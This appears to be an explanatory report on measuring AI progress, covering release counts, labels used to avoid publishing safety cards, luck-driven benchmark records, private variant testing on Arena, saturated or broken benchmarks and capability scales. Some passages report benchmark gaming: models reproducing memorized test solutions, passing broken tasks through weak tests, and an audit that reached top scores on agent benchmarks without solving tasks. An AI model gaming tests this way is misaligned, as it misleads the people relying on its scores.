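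The simplest check on release pace is how much each release improves on the last. If a laboratory's best model gains 12 points a year on some test, it gains 4 points per release with three releases a year and 1 point with twelve. The count is four times as high, but progress is the same. Naming policy can also change the count without changing progress. In 2025 Google issued successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro under one name. One of them gained 24 points on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, which means it would win about 53% of votes against the previous version. In the summer of 2026 Google twice gave Flash a new version number after only three weeks. A company that starts numbering updates it used to make silently will seem to have sped up.

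### Labels that keep the count down

A release can also bring obligations, because leading developers have promised governments to publish safety information about their most capable models, usually in a document called a system card or model card. A company that wants to avoid the work or the delay has a reason to say that a release is not a new frontier model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That was fair by some definitions, since OpenAI had larger models, but Willison noted at the time that GPT-4.1 scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Because definitions of "frontier model" differ, OpenAI could choose one that excluded its newest model.

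Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in 2025 as a "preview", with no model card. Critics said this appeared to violate several pledges, including commitments made at the White House in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). A card appeared three weeks later. Google called the claim that it had broken its pledges "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow with the final version, Fortune reported. That report came in late June. Google also said the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers, so the label delayed the publication of evidence but not necessarily the testing.

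In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved several of the best results in tests by Artificial Analysis, but its model card referred readers to the one for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google presented it to customers as a new model but documented it largely as the old one. A tally of only final versions would leave it out, and a tally of both previews and final versions might count it twice.

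Such labels now have legal consequences. In California, developers must publish a report when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, which the state defines as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. A company therefore gains from calling an update substantial in its advertising and minor in its legal filings. Comparing the two can reveal the contradiction, which is a reason for people who count releases to record what companies claim about each release as well as its name.

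The EU's broad definition of a model makes some of these tricks pointless. Renaming an update does not end the developer's duties, because the update is part of a model the developer already has to document. A public preview probably counts as placing a model on the market, which the AI Act defines as first making it available, whether or not customers pay. A developer could still stop training just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission counts compute over the model's whole life, so further training could bring the total above that threshold.

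### Model releases and the five tests

A count of announced releases is easy to inflate. A count based on Epoch's list of notable models is much harder to inflate but also harder to reproduce. Counting models above a compute threshold makes the total hard to inflate through naming, but it requires compute figures that developers often withhold.

| Test | Announced releases | Notable models | Models above a fixed compute threshold |
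|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | A short round of training and a new version number | A record, a million users or a large training bill | The compute itself, which gets cheaper over time |
| Splitting | Variants with their own claims count separately | Epoch usually lists one version per family | Separate runs must each clear the bar, but updates can inherit earlier compute |
| Number of attempts | Discarded candidates leave no trace | More releases bring more chances of a record | Failed runs rarely become public |
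| Who admits | The developer | Epoch's staff, using written criteria and some discretion | Whoever estimates the compute |
| Repeating the count | Easy, from public announcements | Public data, but conflicting criteria and changing totals | Some estimates could be wrong by a factor of 30 |

A count of large pre-training runs would be the hardest to inflate by splitting, because two half-size runs cost about as much as one full run and would normally produce two weaker models. Outsiders cannot make this count, because developers seldom reveal which products share a run. The European Commission is better placed, since providers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP and must state their estimate of the compute. It could publish a yearly total without revealing training methods, though the total would omit models that never reach the European market.

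## Counting benchmark records

Models usually get onto Epoch AI's list of notable models by setting a record, which means beating every earlier score on the same benchmark. A company that makes enough attempts will set some records without making any progress, although records look harder to inflate than model names because each one has to beat a published score.

### How many records luck produces

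Suppose a laboratory trains several equally good models whose scores differ only by chance. The first score is a record because nothing came before it. The second has an even chance of beating the first. The third is the highest of the three one time in three, since any of them is equally likely to come out on top. Attempt number *n* therefore sets a record with probability 1/*n*, and the expected number of records in *N* attempts is

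1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*

*Extremes and Records* (2019) derives this sum and shows that it grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of *N* plus 0.58. The 1/*n* chance is the same for any distribution of scores, according to *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017). But the gap between the best score and the average depends on the distribution, which the last column below assumes is normal.

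| Equally good attempts | Expected records | Best score above the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

A laboratory would need to test about 12,000 equally good models on one benchmark to expect ten records. If a field breaks the same record thirty times in a few hundred attempts, its models have almost certainly improved.

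Luck produces many more records when attempts are spread over more benchmarks, because the early attempts on each benchmark set most of the records. By luck alone, 27 attempts on a single benchmark set 3.9 records on average, while 27 attempts divided evenly among nine benchmarks set 16.5.

The models a company tests are often variants of one another, with similar scores. If all of them are equally closely related, each is still as likely as any other to be the highest, so the expected number of records within the group stays the same, but the best model's lead shrinks. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the figures in the last column are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), or about a third when ρ is 0.9. The smaller lead matters when another company holds the record. Suppose a laboratory's typical model scores 10 points below a rival's record, and the standard deviation is 5 points. The best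 of 27 unrelated models would on average match the record, while the best of 27 variants with a correlation of 0.9 would fall about 7 points short.

### Breaking a record a centimetre at a time

The pole vaulter Sergey Bubka set 17 outdoor world records between 1984 and 1994, raising the mark from 5.83 to 6.14 metres. His last nine records were one centimetre apart, the smallest step the sport recognises. Each record brought publicity and reportedly a bonus, so he had good reason to raise the mark in small steps. He set one outdoor record in 1985 and four in 1991, so a count of records makes 1991 the better year, even though he raised the mark by 6 centimetres in 1985 and only 4 in 1991.

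An AI company can affect the number of benchmark records by choosing how often to release improved versions, though it cannot choose the exact size of each gain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on this benchmark of software repairs rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the smallest possible gain is 0.2 points, and the same rise could have produced one record or as many as thirty.

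### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a voting site also known as LMArena and now called Arena, keeps the two models in each comparison anonymous. Its statistical method assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) thought it unlikely that one company could take the lead twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

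*The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed records of two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It also used about 5,800 comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models entered under invented names. Meta had 27 of these shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. Including Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, Meta had 43. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could withdraw any of its variants and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

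It is harder to say how many points this added. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they describe its results inconsistently. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If variant scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Arena objected that the simulation's variance was arbitrary. The objection is fair, because the simulated gain is the assumed standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of variants.

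A test on Arena itself is better evidence. Many members of the paper's research team work at Cohere, which has models on Arena. The team entered two identical copies of one of these models, and they scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between the scores will publish the higher one, so random error raises its published score. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would appear about 21 points better than it is.

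New votes can correct for a lucky score. If a company chooses its best variant after 1,000 votes and the released model then collects 2,000 more, the lucky part of its score shrinks to about a third, or 7 points in this example. Arena estimates the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it goes to zero as votes accumulate. A record announced on release day, before many new votes have arrived, keeps most of the lucky gain.

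New votes do not remove lasting differences between variants. Arena considers finding a developer's best variant a useful service, and it is useful if visitors prefer more capable models. But a variant can also win by suiting the questions and tastes of Arena's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's instruction data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this test has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

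Testing more private variants also gives a developer more of this data. Cohere's share of the test questions rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with published parameters together received 29.7%.

The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that in 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Whatever the policy, the number of variants tested per developer ranged from none to 27, and such unequal inflation can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

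Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated on 30 April 2026), include some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Only the developer sees private results, and it may withdraw a variant. Tests of public models run to the end |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | Developers may test several, within Arena's capacity |
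| Retire the same share of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, but more for new or leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also added protections of its own. A developer whose model gets an early score on the public ranking must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the version it will release. Singh and colleagues had found no guarantee that the two matched. A model that Arena tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. In 2025 Arena had promised this label only for developers who tested more than ten models at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a near-identical version of the rules, still allows developers to test several variants privately, so the number of attempts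 behind a first place remains secret.

### Choosing the benchmark

A company can test one model on many benchmarks and announce only the results where it leads. If 11 companies with equally good models all tested them on the same 231 benchmarks, each company would lead on 21 of them on average.

In the data that Baack and colleagues collected from release announcements in 2025, 112 of 139 releases highlighted at least one benchmark. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The first score on a benchmark is always a record, so the only company using a benchmark automatically holds its record. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had made itself.

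These figures show that a count of announced records depends partly on how many benchmarks companies chose to mention. They do not prove that companies hide bad results, because a specialised benchmark may interest only one developer, and the data exclude model cards, where companies may report more tests.

To identify the benchmarks that developers do share, Baack and colleagues rank them by the geometric mean of the number of developers who highlighted a benchmark and the number of releases that did so, which is the square root of the product of the two counts. A plain count of releases would favour the benchmarks preferred by whichever company released the most models, as in this invented example.

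| Benchmark | Releases | Developers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 16 | 7.7 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 10 | 9.8 |

Many more developers support Benchmark B, but A has more releases. A also scores higher on the arithmetic mean of the two counts, because its 30 releases outweigh its small number of developers. In the geometric mean, doubling the number of developers raises the score as much as doubling the number of releases.

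AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most highlighted benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%, so only a few benchmarks would support a count of records across the industry.

Even when announcements use the same benchmark, they may describe it as testing different abilities. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others classed it as a test of reasoning or of agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. A reader could therefore count one result as two records, one in coding and one in reasoning.

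Criticism of a benchmark does little to stop companies using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in 2025 came after the report.

### Benchmarks that fill up

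Once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, no later model can set a higher record on it. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 3,765 benchmarks for images and language. Scores on a large share of them soon approached the maximum, and many others were never widely used. Improvements often came in unpredictable bursts.

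When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the count of records starts again from its fast early phase. If companies release ten equally good models a year and all use the same benchmark for three years, luck produces about 4 records. If a new benchmark replaces the old one every year, luck produces about 8.8 over the same period.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 software tasks and kept 500. Developers soon adopted it as a standard test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

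That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a model that had not memorized any solutions could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or the wording of some tasks, which means the models had been trained on them. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. As scores approached the 84% limit, a new record was increasingly likely to depend on memorization.

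OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so because some tests were too weak to detect incomplete work.

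Faulty tasks do not explain most of a 57-point rise, since the same faults were present when the best score was 23.3%. They matter much more for a record that beats the previous one by a point. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones stay in use, but its first audit published several of the faulty tests and leaked solutions, so other engineers can check them.

Changes to how a tester runs a benchmark can also make older and newer scores impossible to compare directly. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks. It greatly upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may come from the model or the software.

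Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that in an audit, a team at the University of California, Berkeley scored 100% on six benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any of the tasks. A record on those benchmarks could therefore be set without solving any tasks, though the audit does not show that any company had done so.

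### One model, two scores

People sometimes agree on a benchmark score but disagree about whether it belongs to the model alone or to the model and its test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so only with a special test setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

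In September, ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on its answers.

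| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* could hardly avoid choosing among the model's twelve scores, and it quoted the highest in the table, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Choosing the best effort level added little, since all six adapted scores lie within about three points of one another, but choosing the adapted setup added 37 points.

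The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. A harness is the software around a model, and the standard setup is one too. The same model also produced both scores. The adapted runs cost less, about $19,000 against $41,000 for high effort, so the better score did not come simply from spending more on computing. For ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

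Record counts also need to keep the standard and adapted setups separate. Between September and November, the adapted score rose by 0.1 points, from 99.9% to 100%, and that rise made the headlines, although the standard score rose by 7.6 points. A tally that mixes the setups could record a large jump when a company merely switches from one to the other.

### Counting only clear improvements

Competition sites such as Kaggle had met the problem of repeated attempts long before Arena did. Teams there submit answers to a test, the host keeps the correct answers secret, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. A team that keeps whatever scores well gradually fits its answers to the quirks of that particular test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that reveals a new score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. It works with error rates, so lower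 is better:

1. The host chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and starts with an infinitely high best error.
2. For each submission, the host calculates the error on the secret test.
3. If this error is lower than the best so far by more than one step, the host rounds it to the nearest whole step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the host publishes the old best again.

If the best error is 20%, a submission with 19.4% error leaves the leaderboard at 20%, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough. A submission with 18.8% error changes the leaderboard to 19%, and the next one has to get below 18% to change it again.

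Blum and Hardt prove that the best score published by the Ladder is very likely to stay close to the true best, however cleverly teams choose their submissions. With *n* test questions, *k* submissions and a suitable step size, the gap is at most about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), up to a constant. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap can grow as √(*k*/*n*). With 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes the ordinary gap ten times as large but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 13%. The Ladder's limit grows so slowly because the published error can fall only a limited number of times, at most a hundred if each step is one percentage point, so the leaderboard reveals very little about the secret answers. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than about √(log(*k*)/*n*).

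"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its algorithm, the Ladder, with a simple attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote. The result is no better than tossing a coin on new questions, but Kaggle's method gave it a much better score, while the Ladder's score was only slightly wrong. The paper also replays a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. Teams in that competition had barely fitted their answers to the test, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is gaming the leaderboard.

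Requiring a minimum margin for a new record leaves small real improvements uncounted. Blum and Hardt calculate the margin from the results: a new model must win by more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results on each question and *n* is the number of questions. If two models differ on 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, *s* is about 0.32 and the margin is about 1.4 points, or 7 tasks. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then have had room for at most four records instead of thirty. A one-point improvement would not set a record until another improvement brought the total gain above the margin, and if a rival made the second improvement, the rival would get the record for both. With a margin of 5 centimetres, Bubka's 17 outdoor record jumps would have counted as four records.

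The Ladder also depends on the host knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer with 27 anonymous variants is in much the same position as a Kaggle team with 27 accounts, so Arena would have to treat the variants as one participant. A margin also cannot detect a model that learned the answers in training, because such a model may win by a wide margin.

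### Records and the five tests

A margin on a test that an independent host runs makes records much harder to inflate, but it leaves some routes open.

| Test | Announced records | Records above a margin on an independently hosted test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | Low, since another variant, a new benchmark or a better setup may be enough | Higher, but training on leaked answers can still pay |
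| Splitting | Every tenth of a point can be a record | Steps smaller than the margin add nothing |
| Number of attempts | Developers can test privately and publish the best result | Extra attempts add little, if the host links all of a developer's entries |
| Who admits | The developer, who chooses the benchmark and the setup | The host, using one setup for everyone |
| Repeating the count | Scores are public, but the number of attempts usually is not | Outsiders can check the log of scores, but not the secret questions |

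ARC Prize tests models itself and labels each setup, and Arena collects its own votes, so either could add a margin without more information from the companies. The many benchmarks that companies run on their own models have no outside host to do this, and they supply a large part of the records in release announcements.

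## Points on a scale: benchmark scores, capability indices and task length

A count of records doesn't measure how much each record improves on the last. Sergey Bubka's outdoor pole vault records added 31 centimetres in total, and would have added the same amount whether he had set three records or thirty. Adding up the gains instead of counting the records therefore removes the reward for splitting one gain into many small ones. This works for the pole vault because a centimetre is the same length at any height, but a point on a benchmark may not represent the same improvement at every score.

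### Order and distance

A ranking gives the order of things but not the distances between them. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, one point means the same amount everywhere, so a rise from 10°C to 15°C is the same change as a rise from 30°C to 35°C. Percentage comparisons also need a zero that means "none". Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C makes no sense, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

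Most benchmark scores rank models reasonably well, but people read them as if they were interval scales. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, with one at each difficulty level from 1 to 20 and from 26 to 45, and the other 60 all at level 23. A model solves every task whose difficulty does not exceed its ability, and each year's model has an ability 5 units higher than the last.

| Ability | Score out of 100 | Score if the 60 similar tasks count as one |
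|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 15 | 15% | 37% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% |
| 25 | 80% | 51% |
| 30 | 85% | 63% |
| 35 | 90% | 76% |

In the year the models pass difficulty 23, the score jumps from 20% to 80%, which looks like a breakthrough. If the benchmark's designer had kept only one of the 60 similar tasks, the same year would look like a stall. Ability rose by 5 units either way. Both versions rank the models correctly, so the benchmark can still show which model is better. It misleads only when someone treats the slope of the scores over time as the rate of progress.

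The example is easy to correct because it starts with known abilities. The abilities of real models are unknown, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a jump comes from the model or from the mix of tasks.

### Leaps that came from the scoring rule

The way a benchmark scores answers can also create a leap. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that large language models gained some abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grew, and called these abilities "emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the choice of metric. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for partly correct answers.

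Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole five-digit answer right | Whole twenty-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score for getting all twenty digits right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how close each answer came to the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

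A sudden jump in the whole-number score can reflect a real jump in usefulness, for example to an accountant, who needs every digit to be right. The finding matters more for forecasting, because forecasters could have used the per-digit score to anticipate the jump while the whole-number score was still close to zero.

### A lead of 2.7%

Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. It gives the 39-point gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464.

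That percentage has no useful meaning. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the leader is *d* points ahead, its expected share of the votes is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

counting a tie as half a win. For 39 points this gives about 56%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction the same, but it would shrink the "percentage gap" to 1.6%.

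| Comparison on Arena | Gap in points | Gap as published | Gap after adding 1,000 to every rating | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open models, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 73% |
| Closed over open models, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 57% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 56% |
| Closed over open models, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 51% |

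Closed models are those whose developers keep the parameters private, while anyone can download an open model. The same chapter also reports the 49-point gap as 3.3%, because there it is divided by the leader's rating instead of the rival's. A percentage could be meaningful if it described the odds of winning, which, unlike ratings, have a true zero. A 39-point lead means odds of about 1.25 to 1, so the American model was 25% ahead by that measure.

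The label has already led to a faulty comparison. The Next Web compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from May 2023, but those were differences in the share of benchmark questions answered correctly. On Arena, the American lead grew over the last year of the series, from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Both leads are small, and Stanford HAI is right that the two countries' models were close on Arena.

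Two models 39 points apart in Arena ratings are not necessarily close in capability. Suppose 80% of visitors' questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well, and the votes on those split evenly. If the better model wins 80% of the votes on the remaining questions, it wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56% overall, which is about the share a 39-point lead predicts. The lead could therefore come from a large advantage on hard questions and none on easy ones. Arena ratings are close to an interval scale for winning votes from Arena's visitors, but converting votes to capability requires a further assumption.

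### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A benchmark score usually records whether a model succeeded on one attempt. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try and makes its mistakes at random, its score falls to 86% when it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row.

The model's error rate more than quadruples, from 3% to 14%, although the model has not changed. Real mistakes may be less random than that, because a model that misreads a question once may misread it every time.

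Two models with the same single-try score can be different to work with. Suppose model A always fails the same 10% of tasks, while model B has a 10% chance of failing any task on each try. Both score 90% on one try. Over five tries, A succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks, but B does so on only about 59%. A user who can check the answers may prefer B, because trying again usually works, while one who can't is better off with A, provided its failures follow a pattern.

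A percentage point gained near the top of a benchmark also removes a larger share of a model's errors than one gained in the middle. Going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty errors, while going from 97% to 98% removes one in three.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method that psychologists developed for intelligence and school tests. The formula is

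score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*b*) × [*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)])

where *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, each further unit of capability raises the score to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, so equal steps in capability produce smaller and smaller steps in the score. Epoch AI starts from the scores and works backwards to the values of *C*, *D* and α that fit them best.

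The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and a new one has difficulty 3, both with α = 1. A model that scores 88% on the old benchmark has a capability of 2. So does a model that scores 27% on the new one, because a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. But if the new benchmark's α were really 2, the same score would put the second model at 2.5. Every comparison between old and new models depends on estimates of difficulty and α, which come from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most of the models have taken fewer than half of the benchmarks.

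The size of a point and the position of zero are conventions. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, and after a change of scale the same model scored 150. A model with 150 points therefore cannot be called 50% better than one with 100, any more than a person with an IQ of 150 can be called 50% cleverer than average.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, and uses it to judge how fast its models are improving. It estimated the trend through Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, roughly five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the line. Opus 4.7 did not enter the trend directly, because Anthropic fits the line only to models that set a new high. The AECI's slope can therefore depend on one exceptional model, just as a count of records does.

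### Task length

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures capability in units of human time. It gives a model software tasks that it has also given to people with the relevant expertise, and notes how long the people took. A task that takes a person an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, so *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that the method can place any task on the same scale. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

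chance of success = σ(α × [log *h* − log *t*])

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both figures come from the same curve.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. A curve through those two points implies success rates of about 91% on a 15-minute task and 30% on a 48-hour one. The choice of horizon changes the apparent rate of progress as well as the level. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes and 55 minutes, so Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 82% longer and its 80% horizon 27% longer. *METR Time Horizons* calls this recent divergence "pretty weird", because the two horizons had historically moved together.

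The choice of axis matters too. The newsletter Understanding AI lists approximate 50% horizons for five well-known models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Gain on the previous row | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 36 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 140 minutes | 2.2 |
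| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 540 minutes | 2.0 |

On a linear axis, the first three models sit in the bottom 6% of the chart and the line then turns sharply upwards. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line is much straighter. The step to Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table in minutes and the smallest in doublings, but it took only six months, while the step from GPT-4 to o1 took 21. The doubling time fell from about six months to about three, so these five models show acceleration on both axes.

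METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about a 3.3-fold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. METR had by then revised its tests, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. That is still few for measuring a twelve-hour horizon, so a few lucky successes can change the result a lot. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

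Critics have also questioned the human completion times. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders on tasks taken from METR's code, because they already knew the code. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* therefore argues that people should discount the measured horizons substantially. If the right discount were the same for every task, the twelve-hour horizon would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same. But if knowing the code saves proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, the measured growth rate would also be wrong.

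A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve, so even a ranking by time horizon can be wrong. In one check, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed lowered its horizon by about 25%. The fitted curve has a single slope, so perfect results on short tasks make it steeper. Since the model still fails many long tasks, the steeper curve crosses the 50% line at a shorter task length.

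Converting one scale into another combines the uncertainties of both. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* translated the jump in ECI between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings, which implies a horizon of 87 hours. If the jump had equaled two doublings instead, the implied horizon would have been 48 hours.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

In 2026, sceptics combined these problems into a general argument that no existing measure can settle whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, because none can serve as the vertical axis of a chart of AI capability.

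Claims about the speed of progress seem to need an interval scale, on which the distances between scores are meaningful. "Models improved more this year than last year" compares two distances, and a ranking gives only an order. Very rough comparisons of distance may still be possible without a numerical scale. Nearly everyone would agree that a beginner pianist is closer to a good amateur than to a concert soloist. But a dispute over whether progress has sped up by a fifth needs more precision than that.

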